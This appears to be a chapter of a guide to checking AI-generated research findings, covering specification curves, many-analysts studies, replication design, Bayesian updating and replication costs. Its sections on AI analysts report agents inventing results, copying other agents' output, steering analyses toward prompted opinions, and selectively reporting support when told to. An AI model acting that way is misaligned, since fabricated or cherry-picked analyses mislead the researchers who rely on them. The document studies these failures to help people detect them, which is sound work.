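Five decisions with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 analyses. A computer can run them in seconds, so nearly all the work is in choosing the options. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, include an analysis only if it is a justified test of the claim, is statistically valid and does not nearly duplicate another on the list. The recipient should settle the list before seeing any results, because someone who knows which options favour the finding can easily think of reasons to keep or drop them.

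Researchers usually plot the results as a specification curve, where a "specification" is one complete set of choices. The upper half of the graph shows each analysis's effect as a dot, ordered from smallest to largest, with a line for its 95% confidence interval. The lower half is a grid with a row for each option, and the marks under a dot show which options that analysis used. The first things to check are how widely the dots spread and whether they cross zero. The next is whether any row's marks bunch at one end, which suggests that the option pushes the result up or down.

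Suppose the course group comes out ahead in 236 of the 243 analyses, but only 48 have a p-value below 0.05, and 45 of those 48 drop all five people who stopped attending. The direction of the result is then stable, but its significance depends mostly on the decision to drop those five people, which the recipient can now examine on its merits. Since all 243 results come from the same people, they are not separate pieces of evidence.

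The list of options can itself be slanted. An author who leaves out the options that keep any of the five people will report 81 analyses instead of 243. Of those 81, 45 are significant, so the share of significant results rises from 20% to 56%, even though every analysis on the shorter list is defensible. A hostile critic can instead obscure a sound finding by adding dozens of analyses that have little chance of detecting an effect.

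### Asking several analysts

Many-analysts studies became popular after a 2018 project on football by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues. They gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether referees were more likely to give dark-skinned players a red card, which sends a player off. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. An odds ratio of 1 means that dark-skinned players had the same odds of a red card as other players, and 2.93 means they had nearly three times the odds. If any one team had published its analysis alone, readers would not have known how much the answer depended on who did the work.

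The split of twenty to nine somewhat overstates the disagreement, because a non-significant result isn't evidence that referees are fair. But analysts can also disagree about the direction of an effect. In a 2022 project, 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers recorded many features of the teams and their methods, but these features left about 95% of the variation unexplained.

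Someone who wants to run a many-analysts study can follow these steps:

1. **State the claim precisely**, including the quantity to estimate. Otherwise some of the disagreement will be about what the question means.
2. **Give every analyst the same data and documentation**, and keep them from seeing one another's work. This applies to AI analysts too. In trial runs without isolation, Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied other agents' output.
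3. **Ask each analyst for one main result**, with the code.
4. **Convert the results to a common scale**, such as Cohen's *d*.
5. **Have other statisticians check each analysis** for mistakes.
6. **Report every result**, including the awkward ones.

A many-analysts study takes more organising than a multiverse, but it draws on several people's expertise, and no single person decides which choices are reasonable. A multiverse is useful when the owner can't share confidential data, or when the recipient can't find enough willing analysts. It can also cover combinations of choices that no analyst picked.

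### A hundred published claims

The early many-analysts studies may have exaggerated the problem, because their organisers could choose questions on which they expected disagreement. The SCORE programme instead took a stratified random sample of 100 social and behavioural studies. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) picked one claim from each study and gave it, with the original data, to at least five analysts, who used their best judgement. In all, 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

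| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses with an effect within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's *d* | 34% |
| Reanalyses with an effect within 0.20 of the original | 57% |
| Reanalyses that reached the same conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Claims that every reanalyst confirmed | 34 of 100 |
| Claims that more than half of the reanalysts confirmed | 80 of 100 |

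The effect-size rows cover only the 396 reanalyses that could be compared. A tolerance of 0.05 is strict. In the memory study, putting the five people back lowers *d* from 0.4 to about 0.3, which would count as a different result.

Unanimity is also a strict standard, and adding analysts makes it stricter. If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of confirming its claim, all five would agree for only about 22% of claims (0.74⁵). The actual figure was 34%, so some claims drew more dissent than others. The 2% figure is probably the most reassuring one for a recipient. Analysts often disagreed about how large an effect was, or whether the data showed one at all, but they rarely found the opposite effect.

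The data don't support the idea that the dissenters were bad at statistics. Analysts who rated their own expertise higher were no more or less likely to match the original result. Self-ratings are a weak measure, and most of these were high, but other statisticians also reviewed a subset of the analyses. The ones they rated as high quality confirmed the original claim a little less often than the ones they rated as medium.

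The kind of study mattered more. Reanalysts reached the original conclusion 82% of the time for experiments and 69% for observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning anyone to a treatment. Every reanalyst agreed with the original for 17 of the 36 experiments (47%) and 17 of the 64 observational studies (27%). Experimenters usually compare groups made similar by random assignment. Analysts of observational data must decide which differences between people to adjust for, and they have many more variables to choose from. Agreement was no higher for studies with large samples, because a bigger dataset doesn't determine which variables belong in the analysis.

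The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a median *d* of 0.35, compared with 0.43 in the original studies. The original authors may have picked favourable analyses, or the reanalysts may have leaned towards small effects, and Aczel and colleagues can't tell which. The Brodeur team found almost no shrinkage when it checked economics and political science papers, perhaps because it altered the authors' analyses instead of starting afresh.

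Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they could not get and studies that failed an initial rerun, so the whole literature may be less robust than their sample. But some of the disagreement may come from reanalysts' mistakes or their wish to find something new.

Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce the shrinkage but to do little about the spread in results among analysts, because registering one analysis in advance doesn't make it more correct than the others.

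### AI analysts disagree too

Many-analysts studies with human researchers are expensive. One in finance involved 164 teams and about 27 person-years of work. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a similar study that used 150 AI agents and cost $1,558. Each agent got ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed.

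Ninety agents found that trading volume grew about 6% a year, and 60 found that it fell nearly 5%. The first group measured volume in dollars and the second in number of shares. Both results can be right, because fewer shares can be worth more money when prices rise. A question that defined "volume" would have removed most of the spread. The instructions did define how to measure the gap between buying and selling prices, and all 150 agents found that it fell.

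A single model can also give different answers to the same prompt. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models analyse records of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, ten times at each of 48 combinations of settings. The estimates sometimes differed even at the setting meant to make a model's output most predictable. Most of the differences came from choices the model made while preparing the data, about sorting, missing values and which records to include. Most runs still found no significant relationship, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion. Cui and Alexander recommend running any AI analysis several times, with models from at least two providers.

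### Steering the answer

Researchers can change an AI analyst's instructions while holding everything else fixed, which would be hard to do with people. Bertran and colleagues did this in 4,946 runs, using four models and three datasets: the red-card data, a trial of AI help for programmers, and a US survey on television news and political views. Some prompts were neutral, some described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and some told the agent to look for support. The strongest prompt openly encouraged the agent to search through analyses for a good result.

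A separate AI auditor read the transcript of every run and passed 67% of them. The audit was needed because in pilot runs some agents had invented results or recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the strongest prompt and 23% under the neutral one.

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest confirmation-seeking prompt than under the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Removing the runs that failed the audit reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it. Simply calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest effect.

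In another experiment, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents a short paragraph of opinion and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Agents given pro-immigration views tended to find that immigration raised support for welfare, while those given anti-immigration views tended to find that it lowered support. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

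They could also see how the gap arose. Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitted ten statistical models per round, and then chose one of the hundred to report. In the first round the two sides got nearly the same results. One anti-immigration agent saw a negative relationship and took it as evidence. A pro-immigration agent saw nearly the same relationship, attributed it to other differences between countries, and tried an analysis that compared each country with itself over time. Either response is reasonable, but raising the objection only when the result is unwelcome creates bias. The gap grew round by round, and the final choice of which model to report widened it further.

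Reviewers who saw only a summary of each final analysis had little chance of noticing the other 99 models, which are visible only in the full log of runs. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 analyses across four topics. Statisticians reviewed a sample of 40, with three assigned to each analysis, and a majority of the three passed 31 of them.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used the same immigration question and found that an anti-immigration prompt changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or their verdicts. This differs from Miao's result, possibly because Miao's agents had to fit a hundred models and pick one, which gave a belief many chances to affect the outcome.

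Alizadeh and colleagues did find one instruction that changed Claude Code's conclusions, though it hardly changed the estimates. When told to select results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code reported support in 90% of its runs, up from 10%. It had left out the rule for turning a set of estimates into a conclusion. A recipient should therefore read the estimates before the conclusion and compare them with a decision rule set in advance.

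### Cheap selection and cheap maps

One of Miao's agents took about 15 minutes and $1.68 to fit its hundred models. On the immigration question, 71% of the analyses that passed review had a negative estimate, but well over a thousand had a positive one. Anyone who wants a respectable analysis on either side can now get one for about $2, and the vitamin D experiment was a small example of this.

Mapping all the analyses is similarly cheap. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, describes turning a paper into a multiverse as trivial, because a researcher can ask a coding agent to recreate the analysis, then add variations or let the agent suggest them. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data that had passed review, for about $100.

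They use this map to calculate an "m-value", which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses someone could have chosen. Let *t* be the reported result:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ *t*) and (share with a result ≥ *t*)

If 1.5% of the analyses give a result at least as negative as the reported one, m is 0.03. An m-value differs from a p-value in that it reflects how the result might vary with another analysis of the same data, rather than with new data under the same analysis.

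If the human teams' analyses had been typical of the map, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant human results. Significant results are naturally more extreme, but only 16.7% of the agents' own significant results had m-values that low. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also partly reflect a gap in the map, since about 20% of the human analyses used methods that no agent had tried. An unusual analysis may also be the right one if most analysts have overlooked the same problem, so a low m-value is a reason to ask the author why they chose that analysis.

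Gao and Xiao built maps for ten papers from a leading management journal, which they kept anonymous. One AI agent listed the possible choices in each paper, a second judged which were valid, a third ran the analyses and a fourth checked the code. The second agent also chose the significance test before anyone had seen a result. The median paper took 3.2 hours of agent time and cost $56. The ten maps contained 1,755 analyses in total.

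The results varied widely between papers. For one paper, all 216 analyses agreed with the published direction, although the typical effect was about half the published size. For another, 78% of the analyses gave an effect in the opposite direction. The direction of an effect generally held up much better than its statistical significance. Five of the ten papers contained an assurance about a specific choice or diagnostic that their own data did not support.

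The ten papers weren't a random sample, and these maps are not verdicts on them. A model from a second company repeated the exercise and reached the same overall judgement on six of the ten. For one of the others, none of the first model's analyses was significant, but 38% of the second model's were, mainly because the two had chosen different significance tests. A statistician still has to decide which test fits the study.

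### Choices that lists miss

Gao and Xiao's second run also shows how much an incomplete list can change the result. In one paper, the treated and comparison groups were already diverging before the treatment began. The first model adjusted for this in every analysis, and the published conclusion held in 10% of them. The second model did not list the adjustment, and the conclusion held in 46% of its analyses. In every case they observed, an omission like this made the finding look stronger, but an omission could also make a finding look weaker if the missing option supported it. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models.

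ForkSCOPE instead builds the list from code that analysts have already written. Balaji and colleagues applied it to 223 analyses of the red-card data, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams. They found 317 decision points, or forks, with 777 options between them. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the AI agents' choices with a fixed list, and a third of the items they extracted didn't fit it. Of the decision points that analysts reached most often, 60% were missing from that list, including several that arose in more than half of the analyses.

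Most of the 317 forks were rare, and repeat runs of the software on the same input gave totals as low as 281, so the exact number means little. Only 17 forks were both common and contested. Of these, the choice of how to calculate the standard errors was most closely linked to whether an analysis found bias, though many readers would skip it as a technicality.

Reports are a poor source for such a list. Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the AI agents' code from their written reports, and about 53% for the human teams. A recipient should build the list from the code and ask someone who knows the subject what is missing.

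### Agreement among copies of one model

When Gao and Xiao repeated their market experiment with OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 of the 35 agents measured trading volume in shares. Someone who had run only those agents would have seen near-perfect agreement and might never have learned that measuring volume in dollars reverses the trend. Among the Claude agents, only 60 of 150 had measured volume in shares.

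Copies of a model share their training, so they tend to make the same choices and the same mistakes. To measure market efficiency, every agent running Anthropic's Opus model used one family of measures, while 87% of those running its Sonnet model used another. All 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data, and none used the method based on relative changes that 58% of the human finance teams had preferred. The wording of the instructions may partly explain this.

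A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra analysts. If the errors of any two analysts have a correlation of ρ, then averaging *n* analysts is about as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, 150 copies of a model are worth about two independent analysts. With ρ = 0.1, ten people are worth about five. These correlations are invented, and people share habits too, since many learned from the same textbooks. But people who trained in different places and fields probably share fewer habits than copies of one model do.

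Letting the analysts discuss their work can make agreement even less informative. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of Gao and Xiao's market estimates almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports cut the spread by 80–99% among those that settled on the same kind of measure, but mostly because the agents imitated what they read. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% then switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. The recipient should collect every analyst's answer before any analyst sees another's.

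### Agreement about biased data

Even analysts who share no habits use the same data, so all 243 analyses of the memory study, and 29 independent teams, could agree on a benefit that came only from easier word lists. Invented data may look especially robust, because a script that adds four points to everyone's score in one group doesn't produce the dropouts and odd subgroups that make real results fragile.

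One of Gao and Xiao's ten papers shows that a good score can mislead. It claimed that a certain action changed a later outcome, and 91 of 192 valid analyses supported the claim, more than for most of the other papers. The agents then ran a placebo test, which looks for an "effect" at a time before the action could have caused one. Of the 91 supporting analyses, 90 found such an effect. They had apparently picked up a difference that existed from the start between the two groups being compared, rather than an effect of the action.

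The placebo test worked because the dataset included measurements from before the action. The memory study has only a test at the end, so a placebo test can't be run on its data.

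## Designing an independent replication and judging its result

If the memory study still looks sound after 243 analyses, the next step is to repeat it with new participants, which the recipient will usually ask another team to do. Replications can go wrong too, and people argue most bitterly about the result when they haven't agreed beforehand what counts as success. Most of the work in a good replication therefore comes before recruitment begins.

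### Fixing the claim

The team starts by writing down one specific claim, for example that adults from a survey website score higher on a recall test after a four-week course than similar adults who spent those weeks on a waiting list. "The course improves memory" is too loose because it leaves out whose memory, how to measure it, and what to compare the course with. The team should add that everyone who takes the final test counts, so that it can't later drop the people who stopped attending.

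Whoever runs the replication then decides which features of the original study to keep. They can't keep them all, because the people and the date will be different. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, sort the differences into the people or things studied, the treatment, the outcome and the setting. They point out that the time of day probably doesn't matter for a claim about personality and parenting, but may be critical for one about the body clock.

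Tyner and colleagues' *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the report on SCORE's replications, describes a harder choice, posed by a 2009 US study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the claim is about Obama, sitting presidents or national leaders in general.

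Nosek and Errington define a study as a replication if a result that agrees with the claim would raise confidence in it and a result that disagrees would lower it, regardless of how closely the study copies the original procedure. The recipient can therefore ask whoever runs the AI system, "If this study finds nothing, will you believe the claim less?" If the answer is no, the study tests only how widely the finding applies, and the team should change the plan until the answer is yes.

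### Direct and conceptual replication

A direct replication copies the original study, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea in a different way, for instance with a classroom course and a test of memory for people's names. Most replications fall between the two. Nosek and Errington dislike the distinction, partly because researchers who call a replication conceptual often count a success as support for the claim but blame a failure on the new method. They think it makes sense to stay close to the original when nobody knows which details matter.

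Which parts of the original study a replication should change depends on the error the recipient is worried about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* summarises a scheme for this that the psychologist Stefan Schmidt set out in 2009. A team that wants to rule out chance recruits new participants and keeps everything else as close to the original as possible. It changes the measure and the setting to rule out an artefact, such as a reading from a faulty thermometer, and Schmidt recommends the same changes as a check against fraud.

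A team replicating an AI-generated finding about a memory course could give half of the new participants the original recall test and the other half a test that the team wrote itself. With 200 people taking the course and 200 waiting for it, each test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap between the groups. If the gap appeared only on the original test, the team would have good reason to suspect that test.

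The team should also do its own random assignment and scoring, and exclude anyone who took part in the first study. SCORE left 27 replications out of its main results because they had added new data to the original data and so weren't independent.

### Choosing the sample size

For a correlation *r*, this formula gives the approximate number of participants needed:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(*r*))² + 3

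The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the choice of 80% power. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84. Most scientific calculators have the arctanh function. For small correlations, arctanh(*r*) is nearly equal to *r*, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| True correlation | Participants for 80% power | Participants for 90% power |
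|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 124 | 165 |
| 0.10 | 783 | 1,047 |

The two correlations in the table are the median effects in SCORE's original studies (0.25) and replications (0.10). A team that recruited 124 people because it expected the original effect would have about a 20% chance of detecting the smaller one.

Published effects tend to be too large because journals prefer significant results, and small studies often reach significance only when chance inflates the effect. With 50 people in each group, the memory study needed a gap of about 4 points to reach significance. If the course really adds 2 points, any significant benefit found in a study of that size is at least roughly double the true one. So the team should ask the recipient for the smallest benefit that would matter and plan for that, rather than for the 4 points in the paper. For a 2-point benefit, 80% power takes about 390 people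 in each group.

SCORE's replications were mostly much larger than the studies they repeated, with a median of 545 participants against 206. Their median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%, but that figure assumes the true effect was as large as originally reported. A simple study of 545 people has only about 65% power to detect a correlation of 0.10, so some of SCORE's failed replications may have missed real effects that were smaller than the original papers reported.

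### Choosing what counts as success

Suppose the new memory study has 200 people in each group, and the course group scores 1.7 points higher, with a p-value of 0.09. The original difference was 4 points. Whether this counts as a successful replication depends on the measure. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures to their replications, and the share of papers that replicated successfully ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

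| Measure | A replication succeeds if | The 1.7-point result | SCORE papers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical significance | It finds a significant effect in the original direction | Fails (p = 0.09) | 49.3% |
| Original effect in the new interval | Its 95% confidence interval includes the original effect | Fails (−0.3 to 3.7 excludes 4) | 28.6% |
| Small telescopes | Its effect is not significantly below the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | Passes (that effect is 3.1 points) | 69.3% |
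| Meta-analysis | The two studies combined show a significant effect in the original direction | Passes (2.2 points, p = 0.016) | 74.8% |

Statistical significance is the easiest measure to explain, and the only one that Tyner and colleagues could apply to every paper. But it treats p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as opposite results. The researchers' own opinions of whether a study had replicated almost always matched the result of the significance test.

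The confidence-interval measure treats the original estimate as exact, and it gets stricter as the replication gets larger. If 5,000 people took the course, 5,000 waited and the gap was 3 points, the interval would run from 2.6 to 3.4. The replication would fail by this measure, although the course plainly works. The measure makes more sense when the exact size of the effect matters, for example in deciding whether the course is worth its price.

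The small-telescopes measure takes its name from the idea that an astronomer with a small telescope can't credibly report a planet too faint for it to show. Under this measure, a replication fails only if it shows that the effect is too small for the original study to have had a decent chance of detecting it. Weak replications pass too easily because they are too imprecise to rule out a larger effect.

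Meta-analysis gives the highest rate because it includes the original study in the evidence, and every original result in SCORE was positive. Meta-analysis is a bad choice for a recipient who suspects that an AI system invented its data, since it would average any invented numbers with the replication's real ones.

The half-point gap in the earlier example is a failure by all four measures. The measures disagree mostly about middling results, where a team could choose the one that gives the answer it wants. The plan should therefore name one measure, and the report should also give the effect and its interval so that readers can apply others. The plan should also allow a verdict of "inconclusive", which is fairer than success or failure for an interval such as −0.3 to 3.7. That interval is compatible with a useless course and with one nearly as good as the paper reported.

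### Reviewing the plan and reporting the result

In SCORE, an independent editor sent each team's plan to reviewers, who included at least one of the original authors if any agreed. The team registered the approved plan before starting the study. The original authors' objections are valuable at this stage because the authors can't yet know whether they will like the result. With an AI-generated finding, the developer or whoever commissioned the work can take the authors' place, and the recipient should keep a written record of their objections.

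The team then collects the data, runs the registered analysis and reports the outcome, whatever it is, along with any departures from the plan. The recipient also needs to know that the new data are real, because a replication from the same AI company may be just another set of files with all the problems of the first.

SCORE completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals and found a significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims (55.1%). Some papers contributed several claims, and the rate is 49.3% when each paper counts equally. For another 40.4% of papers, the replication found no significant effect, and for 9.7% it found a significant effect with a different pattern from the original. If the true effects were all zero, chance would produce the last result only about 2.5% of the time, so some of these replications probably detected a real difference or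 were themselves biased.

Replications that used existing datasets succeeded about as often (51.4% of papers) as those that collected new data (47.8%), so it is worth looking for a suitable existing dataset before recruiting participants.

These rates are a poor guide to how often AI-generated findings would replicate. Human researchers wrote the papers, which appeared in fairly prominent journals, and SCORE could try to replicate only a small share of the eligible ones. It is also not obvious what the rate should be. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, a reply to the study, argues that nobody can call a rate low without first setting a target. Tyner and colleagues themselves write that the best rate is unknown, since a field that tests risky ideas should expect many false leads.

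### How far the result should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a replication should change the recipient's opinion. Suppose 10% of 10,000 ideas like the memory course are true. Each original study has 80% power, and each replication has 90%. A false idea has a 2.5% chance of passing each test, because only half of the false alarms from a two-sided 5% test are in the predicted direction.

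| | True ideas | False ideas | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any study | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Original result is significant | 800 | 225 | 78% |
| Replication then succeeds | 720 | 6 | 99% |
| Replication then fails | 80 | 219 | 27% |

The probability stays above its initial 10% after the failure because the original study is still evidence for the finding. A failure would be much less informative if the replication had only 50% power, lowering the probability from 78% to 65%.

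The calculation makes several assumptions:

- An idea is either true, with an effect of the size the team planned for, or has no effect at all.
- The two studies' errors are independent.
- Nobody invented data, searched for a good result or hid a bad one.

The last assumption is the least likely to hold for an AI system's original study. If the system could run ten independent tests and report the best, the false-positive rate would be about 40%, and a significant result would leave the idea with only an 18% chance of being true (with power still at 80%). A properly preregistered replication would raise that chance to 89% if it succeeded and lower it to 2% if it failed. Nearly all of the useful evidence would therefore come from the replication.

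The 2.5% figure may be too low even for ordinary human studies. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* uses it for replications but 5% for the original studies. At 5%, the original result in the table would give the idea a 64% chance of being true instead of 78%.

The 10% starting point is close to an estimate for psychology in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015). Psychologists bet on whether 44 studies would replicate, and the researchers used the final prices as probabilities of replication to infer how likely each hypothesis was to be true. The median hypothesis had an 8.8% chance of being true before the original study and 56% after it. After the replications, the median was 98% for the 16 studies that replicated and 6.3% for the 25 that failed.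 These estimates depend on the accuracy of the prices, which pointed to the right outcome for 29 of the 41 completed replications.

A success also means much less if the recipient doesn't hear about the other attempts. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, give a formula for the chance that a claim is true when at least a given number of studies succeed. Suppose ten studies each have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and the starting odds that the claim is true are 1 to 10. If the recipient knows only that at least one study succeeded, the claim has about a 20% chance of being true. If at least three succeeded, the chance is about 90%. The recipient should therefore ask how many replications the team started, as well as how many it reported.

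### Arguing about a failure

The original researchers often reply to a failed replication by pointing to a difference between the two studies, and sometimes they are right. Otto Loewi used frogs to show that nerves can signal with chemicals. Nosek and Errington recount how later attempts to repeat the experiment failed, including some of Loewi's own, until researchers realised that the season mattered. Loewi had used winter frogs, and the hearts of summer frogs respond differently to the chemical, which makes the effect much harder to see.

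Psychologists had a similar argument about the "Mozart effect", Feest's example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when other researchers failed to find an improvement in spatial ability, the researcher who first reported the effect replied that it applied only to one kind of spatial ability and that the others had tested a different kind. That could be true, but a claim narrowed after every failed replication may end up too narrow to interest anyone.

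Some evidence weighs against hidden differences between studies as a general excuse for failed replications. In the 2014 Many Labs project, more than 30 laboratories ran the same set of psychology studies. Simonsohn (2017) notes in *"Many Labs" Overestimated The Importance of Hidden Moderators* that the project found no sign that such differences explained the failures.

Critics also often blame a failed replication on the replicators. After a large project replicated fewer than 40% of 100 psychology findings, critics attributed some of the failures to small samples and other faults in the replications. Researchers later repeated some of those replications, and the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due* (2020) reports that the results didn't support the criticism. The Center had also run the criticized project, so it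 had a stake in the answer. Protzko and Schooler compared 79 laboratories that had each tried to replicate one of four studies, and found no relationship between the researchers' standing and their success at replicating. They measured standing from publication records, which may be a poor measure of skill at running experiments.

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that these disputes can go on forever, because scientists can tell whether an experiment worked only by checking that it gave the right result, but they need an experiment that worked to find out what the right result is. He called this problem the experimenters' regress.

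Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to be detecting about seven signals a day with large aluminium bars. Six other experiments found nothing. According to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Weber criticised all six, and his own critics found fault with five. Collins concluded that evidence alone didn't settle the matter, and that some physicists had to campaign with determination to get the field to treat Weber's experiments as the bad ones.

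The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the physicists had good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists them. The critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, while Weber could not. They swapped data and programs to check one another's work, and still found nothing when they analysed their data by Weber's preferred method. Weber had also made a programming error, and once reported matching signals from two detectors when the data had been recorded four hours apart.

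Collins answered that the test pulses help only if a pulse affects the bar the same way a gravitational wave would. One physicist at the time doubted that it would. But a critic who raises this objection has to explain why the difference matters, and others can test the explanation. Collins is right that no rule can force a stubborn critic to give in, but a recipient only has to decide what to believe, and Franklin's reasons are good enough for that.

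Later gravitational-wave physicists made the test pulses part of their routine. *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, in Nautilus, describes how a few people could secretly add fake signals during a 2010 observing run by nudging a detector's mass with a magnetic field. The others had to search without knowing whether there were any fake signals. When a real signal arrived in September 2015, even Collins was convinced within days, according to *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018). But Collins still thinks sociologists should explain the field's agreement without assuming that the waves are real.

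The memory study's replicators could do something similar by having everyone study some words once and others twice. Repetition reliably improves memory, so if the test misses that difference, its failure to detect a benefit from the course is weak evidence that there is none. The known effect should be about as small as the disputed one, since a test that can detect a large difference may still miss one of 4 points. Because this checks only the test, the team would also need attendance records to show that people took the course.

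If the developer blames the failure on the new volunteers being older, the team can run another study with both younger and older people to see whether the course helps only the young. An explanation like this should count for much less if nobody tests it. Scientists accepted Loewi's seasonal explanation because further tests supported it.

Failed replications can add up even when none is decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example by the psychologists Brian Earp and David Trafimow, in which a researcher's admirer starts with odds of 50 to 1 that a result is true. Ten failed replications follow, each open to some doubt, and each cuts the odds by between 20% and 50%. By the end the odds are about 0.54 to 1, and the admirer thinks the result is probably false.

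### When a false finding replicates

A successful replication can also mislead if it repeats a flaw in the original, such as the faulty testing software. The waiting list could be another such flaw. People who know they are waiting may not try as hard on the final test, and the course group may do better simply because it expects to. Any number of laboratories could copy the design and find the same real gap in scores, even if the lessons didn't cause it. Giving the comparison group an unrelated online course of the same length would be a much better test.

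In the belief calculation, suppose half of the false ideas that passed the original test did so because of a flaw in the procedure, and a copy with the same flaw succeeds 90% of the time. One successful copy then raises the probability that the idea is true from 78% to 87%, instead of 99%. A hundred more successful copies would leave it below 88%, because they can rule out chance but not the flaw.

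A single replication with a different design can provide stronger evidence than many copies of the original study, because it is less likely to repeat the original's errors. Perrin's estimates of Avogadro's number were convincing for this reason, since they came from different methods and still agreed. Two laboratories that share testing software may therefore be less independent than one laboratory that uses two unrelated tests, and two AI replicators built on the same model may likewise share flaws.

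## What replication costs and how long it takes

The memory study would be fairly easy to replicate, since a team needs only a website, some volunteers and a couple of months. Findings about tumours or patients are much harder to replicate, and a single attempt can take years. Most of the evidence on cost and duration comes from a few large projects that measured how often published findings replicate.

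### Five large projects

The psychology project of 2015 tried to repeat studies from three leading journals. After its 2014 round, Many Labs took on further sets of psychology findings. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology picked influential papers on cells and mice. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes what went wrong. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative repeated biomedical experiments from Brazil, each in three laboratories. Its coordinators discuss the project in *Reproducibility*, an interview with the journal *eLife*.

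| Project | Planned or started | Completed | Years | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology project | 113 replications | 100 | 2011–2015 | 270 authors | No comparable figure |
| Many Labs 2 | 28 findings | 28 | Results in 2018 | Teams testing 125 groups of participants | No comparable figure |
| Cancer biology | 193 experiments from 53 papers | 50 experiments from 23 papers | 2013–2020 | 48 laboratories and research companies | $1.52 million, or about $53,000 per paper |
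| Brazil | 180 replications of 60 experiments | 143 replications of 56 experiments | 2018–2025 | 56 laboratories finished | About $208,000, or $1,500 per replication |
| SCORE | Up to 300 papers replicated or reanalysed | 164 papers replicated | 2019–2026 | 865 researchers in the whole programme | At least $6.8 million, including other work |

The psychology projects relied heavily on academics who volunteered their time, so their spending would be a poor guide to the full cost. The rows also count different things. Many Labs had dozens of teams test each of its 28 findings, which is far more work than 28 ordinary replications. This weakens the argument in *The Replication Engine*, where Brodeur and Barbarioli cite the project's output of fewer than 30 studies in several years as proof that replication by hand doesn't scale.

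The $53,000 for cancer biology is the total spending on experiments divided by the 29 papers whose replication plans passed peer review. Dividing the same total by the 50 completed experiments gives about $30,000 per experiment. The project had budgeted $25,000 per paper, and its estimate rose at every stage. The final figure leaves out most management costs and the materials that suppliers donated. IFP's *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), a report from a US think tank, puts the full cost at roughly $75,000 per paper.

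The Brazilian replications cost about a twentieth as much per experiment. The team chose three common laboratory methods, used only materials anyone can buy, and left out experiments it expected to cost more than about $1,300. Its budget probably also excludes most of the wages for the work. A committee that had not seen the results rejected almost a third of the replications for reasons such as departures from the protocol or poor records. After later corrections, *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* counts 90 valid replications, which raises the cost to about $2,300 per valid replication.

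SCORE has no published cost per replication. HigherGov, a site that tracks US government spending, lists $6,758,088 for one agreement between DARPA and the Center for Open Science. Dividing that by 164 papers gives about $41,000 per paper. But the money also paid for a database of claims and for reanalyses, and a second agreement paid for some of the replications.

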